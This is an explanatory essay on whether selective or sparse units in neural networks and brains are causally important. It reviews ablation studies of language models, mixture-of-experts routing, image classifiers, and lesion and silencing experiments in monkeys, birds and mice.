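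| Report | A | B | D | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35°C | 35 | 0 | 35 | Hot |
| 10°C | 10 | 0 | 10 | Not hot |
| 95°F | 0 | 35 | 35 | Hot |
| 50°F | 0 | 10 | 10 | Not hot |

A and B are never active together, and their correlation is −0.62. D has a correlation of 0.44 with each, which gives a clustering method no good basis for grouping it with either. These correlations might suggest that the model has separate systems for Celsius and Fahrenheit. Removing A seems to confirm this, because the model then misses the hot day in Celsius but still gets both Fahrenheit reports right.

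But if someone raises D's threshold to 40, the model misses both hot days, because its two separate converters share a single heat detector. Retraining can also spread a change from one group to the other. If A's output doubled, halving D's sensitivity would correct the Celsius results, but 95°F would then count as 17.5, and the model would no longer classify it as hot.

It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and group units that do different jobs. Suppose two units both respond to full stops. One raises the odds that the next word starts with a capital letter, and the other resets a count of the words in the sentence. If the signal they share has a variance of 9 and each adds independent variation with a variance of 1, their correlation is 9/10. A clustering method would almost certainly group them, even though changing either one need not affect the other's job.

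Correlations also depend on the choice of inputs. If every weather report gave the temperature in both scales, A and B would have a correlation of 1, even though the model's connections had not changed.

### Lobes of SAE features

Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, looked for groups among the latents of an SAE for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. It had about 16,000 latents, of which 41 were active on an average token. They ran 50,000 documents through the model in blocks of 256 tokens and counted how often each pair of latents was active in the same block. Their best measure of co-occurrence was the phi coefficient, which is the ordinary correlation between two on/off quantities:

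$$\phi = \frac{p_{ij} - p_i\,p_j}{\sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)\,p_j(1-p_j)}}$$

Here *p*ᵢ and *p*ⱼ are the fractions of blocks in which latents *i* and *j* are active, and *p*ᵢⱼ is the fraction in which both are active. If each latent is active in 100 of 1,000 blocks and both are active in 80, φ is 0.78. If they are never active in the same block, φ is −0.11.

A clustering method then divided the latents into groups, which Li and colleagues call lobes. With two groups, one was mostly active on code and mathematics and the other on English prose. With three, the prose group split in two, one for short messages and dialogue and one for scientific papers. The researcher chooses the number of groups, so the number of lobes is not a finding.

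Latents in the same lobe also tended to point in similar directions. To test whether this was chance, Li and colleagues grouped the latents by direction and measured how well these groups matched the lobes. The match was 954 standard deviations above the result with shuffled group labels. They also predicted each latent's lobe from its direction, and this worked better than using random directions by 74 standard deviations.

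That shows that latents active in the same documents have related directions. It doesn't show whether the lobes are modules, because Li and colleagues didn't test what happens when a lobe is removed. Two latents can be active in the same block of text without ever being active on the same token. "Theorem" and "equation" appear in the same documents, so their latents would probably share a lobe even if the model processed them in unrelated ways. An SAE trained on a random network would have been a stricter comparison, since its latents also reflect these patterns in the text.

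### Modular wiring without specialized parts

Dividing the connections into modules doesn't guarantee separate functions either. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, built small networks whose wiring they could control precisely, and measured specialization in several ways. Specialization appeared only when the features of the environment were meaningfully separable, and was more likely when resources were scarce.

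Both conditions make sense, because modules that always receive the same information have nothing of their own to specialize in, and modules with plenty of neurons and connections can each process everything. Specialization also varied over time, depending on when information passed between modules and how much could pass. Two modules that look specialized in a single measurement could therefore be generalists a few steps later.

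*Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) reports that forcing a network's weights into separate blocks lowers accuracy and still leaves the blocks without meaningful roles. It instead makes groups of neurons compete for inputs during training. Each group's activity then correlates with particular classes of input, with little loss of accuracy. This looks more like specialization, but the activity of groups A and B in the weather example would also correlate with particular classes of input.

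### Separation that develops during training

Modules can also develop in networks whose wiring doesn't impose them. In the best-known example, from 2022, Katharina Dobs and colleagues compared networks trained to recognize faces with networks trained to recognize objects. As *A tale of two lexica* describes, each kind of network did worse on the other's task, which suggests that the two tasks need different features. Dobs and colleagues then trained one network on both tasks, and it developed largely separate sets of units for faces and objects. They confirmed the split by lesioning each set of units.

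*Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* extends this to networks that learn by telling pictures apart instead of naming them. Silencing face-selective units caused predictable recognition problems. The correlation between how strongly images activated these units and the effect of silencing them was −0.61, so activity accounted for a little over a third of the variation in that effect. Silencing the face units in the first five layers also reduced the sixth layer's response to faces much more than its response to other things. This is evidence that the units are functionally connected, which a shared preference for faces would not show on its own.

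In language models, Han and colleagues tested 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. They used six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They estimated each neuron's effect on the answer from pairs of inputs such as "the key" and "the keys", using the score

$$(z_{\text{original}} - z_{\text{alternative}}) \times \text{gradient}$$

where *z* is the neuron's activation and the gradient is how sensitive the model's preference between the answers is to that activation. Among the top 0.1 percent of neurons for each task, two tasks from the same domain shared 12.9 percent on average, and two from different domains shared 3.0 percent.

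Ablation supported the division. Removing one task's neurons lowered accuracy by an average of 25.9 percentage points on other tasks in the same domain and 2.5 points on tasks in other domains. Language had the cleanest separation. For the reasoning domains, the drops within and outside the domain were 32.0 and 3.0 points for formal, 16.0 and 4.1 for physical, and 7.9 and 2.0 for social reasoning. GPT-2, an old model that can't do the reasoning tasks, showed only the split between language and everything else, so the finer divisions are probably not just a matter of vocabulary.

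This is some of the best evidence for modules in language models. The neurons for all four domains are mixed together in the same middle and late layers, so the modules are not separate regions. But the method can overlook shared neurons, because a neuron that is equally active for both inputs in a pair scores zero, however much the model depends on it. Han and colleagues got similar results when they replaced activations with zeros or averages, but this check doesn't cover neurons they never selected. The overlap between domains is only 3.0 percent, but that is at least 30 times what two random selections would share.

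Han and colleagues also use their result to ask why brains have modules. One explanation is that separate groups of neurons save energy by keeping most of the brain quiet. A language model's training doesn't reward saving energy, so that can't be the only reason modules form. Sparse activity might still contribute, since it develops in transformers even without that reward.

### Where mixture-of-experts models send tokens

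Mixture-of-experts models seem like the ideal place to find modules, because their designers build in both separate parts and sparse activity. In each layer, a router scores every expert and uses only the best few:

$$\mathbf{y} = \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{top } k} g_i\,E_i(\mathbf{h})$$

Here **h** is the token's current state, *E*ᵢ is an expert, and *g*ᵢ is that expert's weight, which depends on the scores *P***h**, where *P* is a learned matrix. If the experts were modules for different subjects, tokens from different subjects should go to different experts.

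*Mixtral of Experts* (2024) found little sign of specialization among experts when comparing text from sources such as code repositories and scientific papers. *RouterInterp* (2026) also found that most experts received tokens from each source at or below the overall rate. But an expert might still specialize in many narrow, unrelated kinds of text that are spread evenly across the sources, which would make it the expert-level version of a polysemantic neuron.

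Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, went further and reported a "standing committee", a few experts in each layer that dominate routing whatever the subject. They sorted the exam questions in MMLU, a standard benchmark, into nine domains and ranked the experts in three models by average routing weight. In OLMoE, two domains typically shared seven or eight of their top eight experts. In one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, four of the 64 experts received 70.5 percent of the weight, compared with 6.25 percent if it had been shared equally. The routing therefore has high pseudosparseness.

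However, they recorded routing at the last token of each question by default. Multiple-choice prompts usually end the same way whatever the subject, so similar routing there is not very surprising. They repeated the analysis on web text in ten languages and again found small committees, but mostly with different members. In the 14 layers of DeepSeek-V2-Lite for which they list both committees, only 8 of the 28 members for web text were also members for exam questions. That is more than the roughly one expected by chance, but the committee clearly depends on the kind of text.

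*The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026) offers an explanation for such committees. Because the scores are a linear function of **h**, tokens with similar states get similar scores, so anything that makes states alike will send tokens to the same experts. Tokens with different states can also go to the same experts.

They found an extreme case in gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model. Its late layers used nearly the same experts to read an exam question and an encyclopedia passage about Wimbledon. Keeping only 12 of the 32 experts in the last two layers raised the loss on prompts by less than 10 percent. But the same cut raised the loss substantially when the text included the model's answers, so the removed experts mattered once the model began to write. The researchers suspect that the late layers were preparing the opening words of the answer, which are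 much the same for every prompt.

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) argue in *The Expert Strikes Back* that experts do specialize, but in narrow tasks instead of subjects. One OLMoE expert, for example, closes brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX. The researchers had a language model describe hundreds of experts, and most descriptions predicted reasonably well when the expert would be active. They then wrote new sentences to match the descriptions of 30 experts. The expected expert was usually among the main direct contributors to the target word, and it was unused 80 percent of the time on sentences written for other experts.

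Narrow tasks would fit the even spread of sources that *RouterInterp* found, because brackets and suffixes occur in many kinds of text. But Herbst and colleagues calculated contributions from ordinary activity, without removing any experts. If two experts both promote the right word, each can contribute a lot without being necessary.

### What happens when experts are missing

Wang, Xu and colleagues removed the committee from single layers of DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Accuracy fell from 39 percent to 12 percent for an early layer, 9 percent for a middle one and 3 percent for a late one. Guessing would get about 25 percent on four-option questions, and even on the questions it still answered, the model was right only 5 to 19 percent of the time. The removal probably disrupted the form of the answers as well as the knowledge behind them, so the drop is weaker evidence that the committee is essential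 than it looks. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't systematically compare removing the committee with removing random experts.

In *From Observation to Intervention*, Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026) tested whether routing statistics predict which experts matter. They used three models, including DeepSeek-V2-Lite, and four statistics, such as how often an expert is used. At each of 200 tokens, they compared the change in loss from removing the highest-ranked active expert with the change from removing the lowest-ranked one. They did this for every statistic at five layers of each model. The statistic did not reliably identify the more important expert in any of the 60 cases.

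One reason is redundancy. OLMoE has 16 layers. In those tested among the first ten, removing seven of the eight active experts from one layer at a single token raised the loss by less than 0.083 on average. In the last layer, removing just two raised it by 0.155. The small effects in earlier layers don't mean that a model could lose those experts everywhere at once.

Much smaller experts may be less interchangeable. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) reports that individual experts have clear roles and can be used to control the model's output. But its experts are rank-1, so each can write in only one direction, which makes them closer to single neurons than to ordinary experts.

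*How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria, 2026) reports the most direct test of modularity. The team studied Command A+, a model with 218 billion parameters that uses 8 of 128 routed experts per token. They picked a family of 16 experts for each of six kinds of text, using only routing, and fixed their predictions before removing any experts. A family counted as a module if removing it did more damage than removing 16 random experts and its largest side effect was at most a third of its main effect.

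The table gives the increase in loss. The random limit is the average for random experts plus two standard deviations. For side effects, languages are compared only with other languages, and skills only with other skills. The strict rule also allows for uncertainty in the measurements.

| Family removed | Main effect | Random limit | Largest side effect | Module by the strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
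| Arabic | 1.80 | 0.64 | 0.43 (English) | Yes |
| Spanish | 1.29 | 0.58 | 0.43 (Arabic) | No |
| Chinese | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.37 (English) | No |
| Mathematics | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.08 (general) | No |
| Code | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.17 (mathematics) | No |
| General | 0.10 | 0.19 | – | No |

Five of the six families had a real effect, but only Arabic was clearly selective. Salomone and colleagues suggest that routers can easily separate a language with its own script and vocabulary, while skills such as mathematics and coding share components. But Chinese also has its own script, and it fell far short of being selective.

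They also masked up to 32 of the experts most shared across different kinds of text. Accuracy on a harder version of MMLU fell gradually, by only about 11 points, whereas DeepSeek-V2-Lite collapsed. The models differ greatly in size, so both results could be right, but the smaller drop is a reason not to assume that widely used experts are indispensable.

The verdicts also depended on the choice of measure. Removing the mathematics family lowered accuracy in both mathematics and general reasoning, but the effect looked selective when measured by the loss on correct solutions. The accuracy tests were small, and the drop in mathematics was four questions out of 25. Removing the code family did not change how many programming problems the model solved, but it raised the loss on the text of those problems by 1.29. The Spanish family passed on one collection of text and was right at the limit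 on another.

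## Information that is present and information that is used

A monkey can learn to watch a moving pattern and report its direction by looking at one of two targets. While the monkey is deciding, many cells in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) fire faster and faster if it is going to choose the target in their part of the visual field. Their firing rises more steeply when the motion is stronger. This looks like LIP adding up evidence until it reaches a decision, and many neuroscientists interpreted it that way.

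Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016), in *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, tested this by silencing the cells. They compared LIP with the middle temporal area (MT), where cells respond to particular directions of motion. First they measured each cell's choice probability, the chance that it fires more on a trial with one choice than on a trial with the other when both trials show the same pattern. A cell whose firing is unrelated to the choice has a choice probability of 0.5. They then infused muscimol, which stops cells from firing, and used electrodes to confirm that it had worked.

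| | MT | LIP |
|---|---|---|
| Average choice probability | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Sessions with silencing | 6 | 21 |
| Loss of sensitivity to motion | 68.5% | 3.7% (not significant) |

Silencing LIP made no measurable difference to the monkeys' choices about the pattern, even though LIP tracked those choices more closely than MT did. When MT was silenced, the monkeys performed normally if the pattern moved to a part of the visual field that the silenced cells didn't cover, so drowsiness doesn't explain the effect of silencing MT. The drug did have some effect in LIP. When the monkeys were free to pick either of two remembered targets, they picked the one on the affected side about 9 percent less often.

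A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose that a decision depends on the sum of 100 MT cells with independent noise. Each cell then has a correlation of 1/√100, or 0.1, with the sum. If ρ is a cell's correlation with the quantity that determines the choice, and the noise follows a bell curve, its choice probability is

$$\text{CP} = \frac12 + \frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\!\left(\frac{\rho}{\sqrt2}\right)$$

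For ρ = 0.1 this gives 0.545, close to the MT average. Real MT cells share some of their noise, so 100 is not an estimate of how many cells the monkey uses. A cell elsewhere that receives a noisy copy of the finished decision, with ρ = 0.44, would have a choice probability of 0.70, but removing it would not affect the decision. *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex* compares choice-related activity in a single area before and after silencing the local cells, to look for both signals that contribute to the decision and signals that reflect it.

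### Four causal claims

A unit, or a group of units, is

- **causally relevant** to a behaviour if changing it changes the behaviour,
- **necessary** if the behaviour fails without it,
- **sufficient** if activating it produces the behaviour,
- **specific** if changing it affects that behaviour much more than others.

All four are usually matters of degree, and all depend on the task. "Sufficient" also has a stricter meaning in research on circuits, where a group is sufficient if the behaviour continues when everything else is removed. Flipping a light switch is sufficient to turn on a lamp in the looser sense, but the switch is not sufficient in the stricter sense because the lamp also needs the wiring.

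Selectivity and sparseness imply none of these. In an invented network that has to recognize French, units A and B are both active on French text and exactly zero on everything else. The table shows four ways later layers might use them.

| The network answers "French" if | French text, A removed | English text, A switched on | A is |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is active | Wrong | "French" | Necessary and sufficient |
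| A or B is active | Right | "French" | Sufficient |
| A and B are both active | Wrong | Not "French" | Necessary |
| B is active | Right | Not "French" | Neither |

A is perfectly selective in all four cases, and recordings of A would be identical across them. In the last case, A isn't causally relevant.

Because A is inactive on inputs in other languages, removing it can only affect French, as with the 12 French neurons. But the damage may not be specific to one function, because A might carry something that the network needs for every task in French, such as grammar, arithmetic and recalling facts.

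The usual measures of sparseness and selectivity also don't account for how strongly a unit affects the rest of the system. Dividing all of unit A's outgoing weights by 1,000 would leave both measures unchanged but shrink the effect of removing A about a thousandfold.

Studies of human vision show a similar difference between information that is present and information that is used. Hu and colleagues cite work in which researchers could decode an object's category from many parts of the visual system, but only some of those signals predicted how people categorized the object.

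### The dispute over LIP

Katz and colleagues' result is good evidence that the cells they silenced were not necessary for that task. It doesn't show that LIP is irrelevant to decisions, and they acknowledge that other areas might do the same work in parallel.

Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022), in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, looked for an effect of inactivation that fades over time. They mapped the relevant cells in four monkeys, silenced about 1.5 times as much tissue as the earlier study, and analysed the first 100 trials separately. This time, all four monkeys chose the target on the affected side less often. In sessions with a clear bias, they were initially right about 60 percent of the time when the correct target was on that side, and 80 to 100 percent when it was on the other.

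The bias faded over a few hundred trials and was nearly gone by trial 500, although the cells were still silent. In the three monkeys that received muscimol, it also shrank from one session to the next. Averaging over long or repeated sessions could easily hide such an effect.

This may not fully explain the earlier result, since Katz and colleagues looked for changes within and across sessions and found none. Jeurissen and colleagues suggest that the smaller injections left enough LIP cells working to compensate more quickly. They also suggest that the earlier moving pattern was so conspicuous that the monkeys didn't need to add up evidence over time. The second explanation seems weaker because Katz and colleagues got the same result with the moving dots used in earlier LIP studies.

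Silencing LIP made the monkeys favour one side but did not consistently make them worse at judging the evidence. Jeurissen and colleagues expected mainly a bias, because the LIP in the other hemisphere was still working. But parietal damage can also make an animal neglect one side of space, and they compare their result to a mild form of this neglect. The experiment therefore strongly supports the claim that LIP affects the choice, but gives much weaker support to the claim that LIP adds up the evidence.

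In the main experiments of the other two studies, a target was in the silenced part of the visual field and the moving pattern was not. In *Posterior parietal cortex plays a causal role in perceptual and categorical decisions* (2019), Yang Zhou and David Freedman compared this layout with one that placed the pattern there, and found that silencing LIP then impaired performance more. *Effector-dependent neural representations of perceptual decisions independent of motor actions* (2025) interprets this group's work as showing that LIP helps to evaluate what the monkey sees. On this account, Katz and colleagues measured the wrong contribution, because LIP may matter more for judging the motion than for deciding where to look.

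Finding number-selective cells in a brain area is not good evidence that the area is specifically for number. Other researchers had reported LIP cells tuned to the number of items in a picture, which suggested that the area might be important for a sense of number. But *Pharmacological inactivation does not support a unique causal role for intraparietal sulcus* reports that silencing areas in this part of the brain impaired judgments of colour as well as number.

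How silencing a brain area changes behavior can reveal more than the size of the change. *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions* reports that monkeys took longer to judge the direction of motion when researchers silenced the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps control eye movements. The delay was longer when the motion was weak, and on the hardest trials it was about five times the delay that silencing caused in simple eye movements. We would expect this pattern if the monkeys needed more evidence before they stopped deliberating. Silencing the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) doesn't have that effect. Both areas have decision-related activity, but they seem to contribute different things to the decision.

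### Selective units in image networks

Researchers can remove any unit from an artificial network and check directly whether the selective ones matter most. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, did this in three networks that classify images. They defined a unit's class selectivity as

$$\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{\text{other}}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{\text{other}}}$$

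where μ_max is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_other is its average for all the other classes. A unit that responds to just one class scores 1.

A unit's selectivity poorly predicted how much the loss rose when the unit was removed. The correlation was 0.095 in a network that classifies handwritten digits and −0.428 in one trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The negative correlation came mostly from early layers, and later layers showed no relationship. In a larger network trained on ImageNet, removing selective units also did no more damage than removing others.

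One limitation is that a useful unit may respond to several classes. CIFAR-10 has six kinds of animal and four kinds of vehicle. A unit with an activation of 1 on every animal and 0 on every vehicle would have a selectivity of only (1 − 5/9)/(1 + 5/9), or 0.29, even though detecting animals is useful. Morcos and colleagues caution that their result may not apply to units selective for features rather than classes.

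Another limitation is that overall accuracy may barely change even when accuracy on particular classes drops sharply. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) studied a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place. Removing a unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 percent, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and 15 on bedrooms. A loss of 23 points in one class out of 365 lowers the overall figure by only 0.06 points. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points.

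Zhou and colleagues found that removing more selective units did more damage to the worst-affected class, but less damage to overall accuracy. Picking the worst of 365 classes exaggerates the damage a little. With 200 test images per class, if removing a unit randomly changed 5 percent of the answers from right to wrong and another 5 percent from wrong to right, the worst class would appear to lose between 6 and 7 percentage points. The losses for beds and waterfalls are much larger than that, and they occur in the classes one would predict from the images that activate each unit most strongly.

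Removing groups of units had larger effects. Removing the five most important units for a class lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing the same number of randomly chosen units had almost no effect.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, asked whether networks need selective units in the first place. Removing a unit can't answer this, because the rest of the network learned to work with that unit present. They instead added a term to the training objective that rewards or penalizes selectivity:

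$$\text{loss} = \text{classification error} - \alpha \times \text{average selectivity}$$

A negative α makes units less selective. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, it reduced selectivity by a factor of 2.5 with no loss of accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a loss of only about 2 percent. In another network, reducing selectivity raised accuracy by more than 2 percent. Increasing selectivity lowered accuracy in all the networks. Further tests suggested that the networks hadn't just moved the selectivity from single units to combinations of units.

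This is convincing evidence that image networks can work well without class-selective units. But it is compatible with Zhou and colleagues' results, because a network can rely on a bed detector even if it could have learned to work without one. Explaining how a particular network works requires knowing which units it uses, whether or not another network would need them.

### Selectivity and importance in newer models

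Language models have so many neurons that removing one may have no measurable effect. Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, removed neurons from a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters and measured the loss on its written reasoning. Removing a single neuron typically changed the loss by about a quarter as much as a perturbation the size of a rounding error did.

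Mishra then ranked the neurons by importance separately on each half of the data. The two rankings had a correlation of only 0.06 for single neurons, 0.37 for groups of 30 and 0.78 for groups of 100. By the standard correction for noisy measurements, even a perfect relationship between selectivity and importance would appear as a correlation of about 0.33 for single neurons, compared with 0.94 for groups of 100. A weak correlation in such a model might therefore mean only that the importance of a single neuron can't be measured reliably.

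Importance also depends on the outcome measured, as it did for the bed detector. Mishra ranked attention heads by their effect on the final answer and, separately, by their effect on the reasoning. Removing the lowest-scoring heads did much more harm under the final-answer ranking, with accuracy 28 and 32 percentage points lower in two models than under the reasoning ranking. The reasoning usually states the answer already, so even an important head can seem to have almost no effect on the final answer.

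*From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) gives an example of units that are selective and causally relevant but not necessary. GPT-2 small can complete a sentence such as "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a book to" with "Anna". Munigety trained an SAE on the model's activations and found 15 latents highly selective for particular names.

Removing a latent lowered the logit difference between the right and wrong names by 0.7, from an average of 3.73. A logit difference is the natural logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities, so the right name went from being about 42 times as likely as the wrong one to about 21 times. This drop rarely changes which name the model picks. Even with all 15 latents removed, the model was right on 98 percent of prompts.

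More selective latents tended to have smaller effects, with a correlation of −0.56. If this is based on just the 15 latents, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.83 to −0.07. Rewording the prompts weakened the latents' effects considerably, even where the latents still responded to the right names. This is more worrying for anyone who wants to monitor a model, because a latent can remain a good detector when the model relies on it much less.

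Other studies find that selectivity does help predict importance. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) examines neurons that respond to only one sense of an ambiguous word, such as "match" or "light". In models with up to 345 million parameters, removing these neurons changed the predictions three to five times as much as removing comparable groups of neurons. In GPT-2, removing them raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 0.55 on sentences with the preferred sense and slightly lowered it on sentences with the other sense. This is fairly good evidence of specificity, although the changes were small. In models with 12 to 13 billion parameters, the effect was only 1.2 to 2.1 times that of removing comparable groups.

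The number of units removed also affects the comparison. Kryvosheieva and colleagues repeated their experiment on grammar units with smaller and larger sets of units. The table shows the average loss of accuracy in percentage points.

| Share of units removed | Grammar units | Random units |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5.3 | 1.0 |
| 1% | 7.6 | 1.7 |
| 5% | 15.2 | 12.7 |

Removing the largest selection of units did the most damage, but removing random units did nearly as much, so most of that damage probably has little to do with grammar.

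Han and colleagues, who selected neurons by estimated effect, also read what the models wrote after ablations. Without the neurons for a language task, the models made grammatical errors but could still mostly reason. Without the neurons for physical reasoning, they reached wrong conclusions in well-formed sentences. A difference in importance between the two sets of neurons would not easily explain both results alone.

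Selective units can also matter for one task and not for another. Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026), in *Category-selectivity in ANNs differs systematically from human fMRI responses*, used a standard brain-imaging test to find units selective for faces, scenes, bodies or words in 35 artificial networks. All the pretrained networks had such units, and the untrained ones did not. But the units were neither necessary nor sufficient for predicting activity in the matching areas of the human brain. Silencing face-selective units does harm face recognition in some networks, but recognizing faces and predicting brain scans are different tasks, so a claim that units are necessary has to specify the task.

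### Cases where sparse activity led to the right cells

Researchers have sometimes used sparse activity to identify cells that interventions then confirmed were important. In the best cases, the recordings gave them reason to expect a specific effect that general disruption would be unlikely to produce.

Male zebra finches repeat a short song, or motif, that lasts up to about a second. In 2002 Richard Hahnloser, Alexay Kozhevnikov and Michale Fee recorded from cells that send signals from a brain area called HVC to a motor area called RA. Each cell fired a single burst of about six milliseconds per motif, always at nearly the same point in the song. This suggested that the cells keep time during the song, with each group of cells triggering the next.

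If that is true, slowing activity in HVC should stretch the whole song. Michael Long and Fee tested this in 2008 by cooling HVC, which slows its cells without silencing them. The song slowed by up to 45 percent, at every scale from single notes to the whole motif, while the sounds hardly changed. Cooling RA had no observable effect on timing. Silencing HVC could have shown only that the bird needs it to sing, whereas cooling it provides evidence of its causal role in timing.

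The evidence that the sparse cells themselves control the song's timing is less direct, because cooling also affected HVC's inhibitory cells, which are active through much of the song. In 2016 Kosuke Hamaguchi, Masashi Tanaka and Richard Mooney argued that the timing depends on a larger loop between the forebrain and the brainstem that includes HVC. The single bursts led researchers to an area that affects timing, but they don't establish that the clock is entirely there.

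Experiments on memory in mice can target the active cells more precisely. In *Optogenetic stimulation of a hippocampal engram activates fear memory recall* (2012), Xu Liu, Steve Ramirez and colleagues studied the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus where only a small share of cells is active in any one situation. They used mice in which recently active cells produce a light-sensitive protein, and a drug in the food to control when this could happen. The experiment had three steps:

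1. They stopped the drug and gave the mice electric shocks in one box, so that the cells active during the experience became sensitive to light.
2. They restarted the drug to prevent further labelling, and put the mice in a different box, where they had no reason to be afraid.
3. They shone light into the dentate gyrus, and the mice froze, as mice do when they are afraid.

The controls make this persuasive. Light did not cause freezing in mice that had a similar share of light-sensitive cells but had never received shocks. It also did not cause freezing when the labelled cells had been active in a harmless box, even if the mice had received shocks in a different box. Freezing therefore depended on which cells the light activated, not just on how many.

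This shows that activating the cells is sufficient to trigger signs of the memory in an otherwise intact brain, but not that the cells store all of it or that recall needs them. In 2014 Christine Denny and colleagues tested necessity by silencing cells in the dentate gyrus or CA3 that had been active during learning, which prevented the mice from showing the memory. In both experiments, the researchers only needed to label the cells that were active during one experience. They didn't need to know everything the cells respond to, as they would to call one a "Jennifer Aniston cell".

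Electrical stimulation has also confirmed that some face-selective areas affect how people see faces. In 2012 Josef Parvizi and colleagues stimulated two such areas in a patient who had electrodes in his brain for epilepsy treatment. The faces of people in the room appeared to change shape, but not when the researchers only pretended to stimulate.

But a site's selectivity did not reliably predict the effect of stimulating it. In 2014 Vinitha Rangarajan and colleagues tested ten patients, five with electrodes in the left fusiform gyrus and five with electrodes in the right. Both sides had sites that responded selectively to faces. Only stimulation on the right changed how patients saw faces, while stimulation on the left caused other visual effects, such as flashes of light.

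Sebastian Moeller and colleagues (2017) found a similar problem for specificity in monkeys. Stimulating face-selective areas strongly distorted the monkeys' perception of faces and left their perception of many other objects unchanged, but it also affected how they perceived some objects, such as apples. Some of the affected objects did not activate the stimulated area at all, so recordings alone would not have predicted the effect on them.

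A final experiment tested how few active cells can affect behaviour. In *How many neurons are sufficient for perception of cortical activity?* (2020), Henry Dalgleish and colleagues trained mice to lick when light activated cells in the part of the cortex that processes touch from the whiskers. When the researchers varied the number of activated cells, the mice began to detect the stimulation at about 14 cells, and performance levelled off at about 37. The mice detected the stimulation even though it suppressed many neighbouring cells.

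Such small numbers support the assumption behind sparse coding that the rest of the brain can use a signal from very few cells. But the researchers chose how many cells to activate, and the mice had a lot of practice at detecting them, with the threshold changing as they learned. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a mouse normally relies on 14 cells to feel something touch its whiskers, or that those cells have a special role in touch.

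## What a lesion does and does not show

Interventions can answer questions that recordings can't, but finding that removing part X impairs ability A doesn't by itself show that X performs A. Removing a house's fuse box, for example, stops the washing machine by cutting off its power. Concluding that X performs A requires three conditions, any of which can fail: the rest of the system carries on as before, X isn't something that many other abilities also need, and X performs A itself instead of supplying something that A requires.

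### Off-target effects

Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, compared temporarily silencing a brain area with permanently removing it. They trained rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Each rat learned to do this with its own precise sequence of paw movements. Earlier work had shown that rats can still perform such a sequence after losing their motor cortex. But when Otchy and colleagues injected muscimol, the drug used to silence LIP, into the motor cortex of five trained rats, the rats' timing and movements became much worse.

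One rat went through both procedures. It had serious trouble under the drug but performed normally 10 days after the researchers permanently destroyed its motor cortex. The drug disrupted its performance more, even though it directly affected a much smaller volume of tissue than the lesion removed.

The same thing happened in zebra finches. An area called Nif sends excitatory signals to HVC, which affects the timing of the song. Five birds began singing again two days after losing Nif on both sides, and their songs were much the same as before. Otchy and colleagues used muscimol to silence Nif in five other birds. These birds usually sang within 20 minutes, but their songs resembled the unstructured babble of young birds, or of adults without HVC. Injections slightly above Nif, closer to HVC, had no effect, so the change in song was probably not caused by the drug leaking into HVC.

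To see what happens in the first hours after a lesion, researchers destroyed Nif on one side of the brain while recording from HVC. In the four birds that lost more than 80 percent of Nif, activity in HVC fell sharply and some of the first songs were badly degraded, but the songs were back to normal by the second day. Relearning can't explain the recovery in the birds with lesions on both sides, because their songs were already normal when they first sang again.

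Suppose an HVC cell fires when its total input reaches 12, and it receives 10 from the previous cells in the song's sequence and 3 from Nif. Without Nif the total is 10, so the cell stays silent and the song breaks off. If the cell then lowers its threshold to 9, the sequence runs again. Otchy and colleagues simulated a chain of cells that regulate their own activity in this way. The simulated songs at first slowed down and often ended early, as the real birds' songs did. The researchers couldn't rule out other explanations for the recovery.

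A circuit is "permissive" for a behaviour if the behaviour needs the circuit's activity at the time but gets no essential information from it, and "instructive" if it supplies information or computation that the behaviour can't get elsewhere. Nif seems to be permissive for singing a learned song, and the motor cortex for performing a learned sequence. Both may be instructive for something else. Rats, for example, need their motor cortex to learn the sequence.

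Temporary silencing can therefore exaggerate what an area does. *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior* (Reardon, 2015) reports that the discrepancy did not surprise Karl Deisseroth, a pioneer of controlling brain cells with light. He said that the brain works on several time scales, so any one manipulation may reveal only part of the picture.

### Compensation and self-repair

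Permanent lesions can have the opposite problem, because other areas may take over. *Methods matter*, a review of lesion techniques, gives an example from the control of eye movements in monkeys. Electrical stimulation of either the frontal eye field or the superior colliculus makes the eyes move, and both areas connect directly to the brainstem circuits that drive the eye muscles. A monkey that permanently loses one area has trouble moving its eyes for only a short time, but the trouble lasts if it loses both. Someone who studied only single lesions could conclude that neither area matters much.

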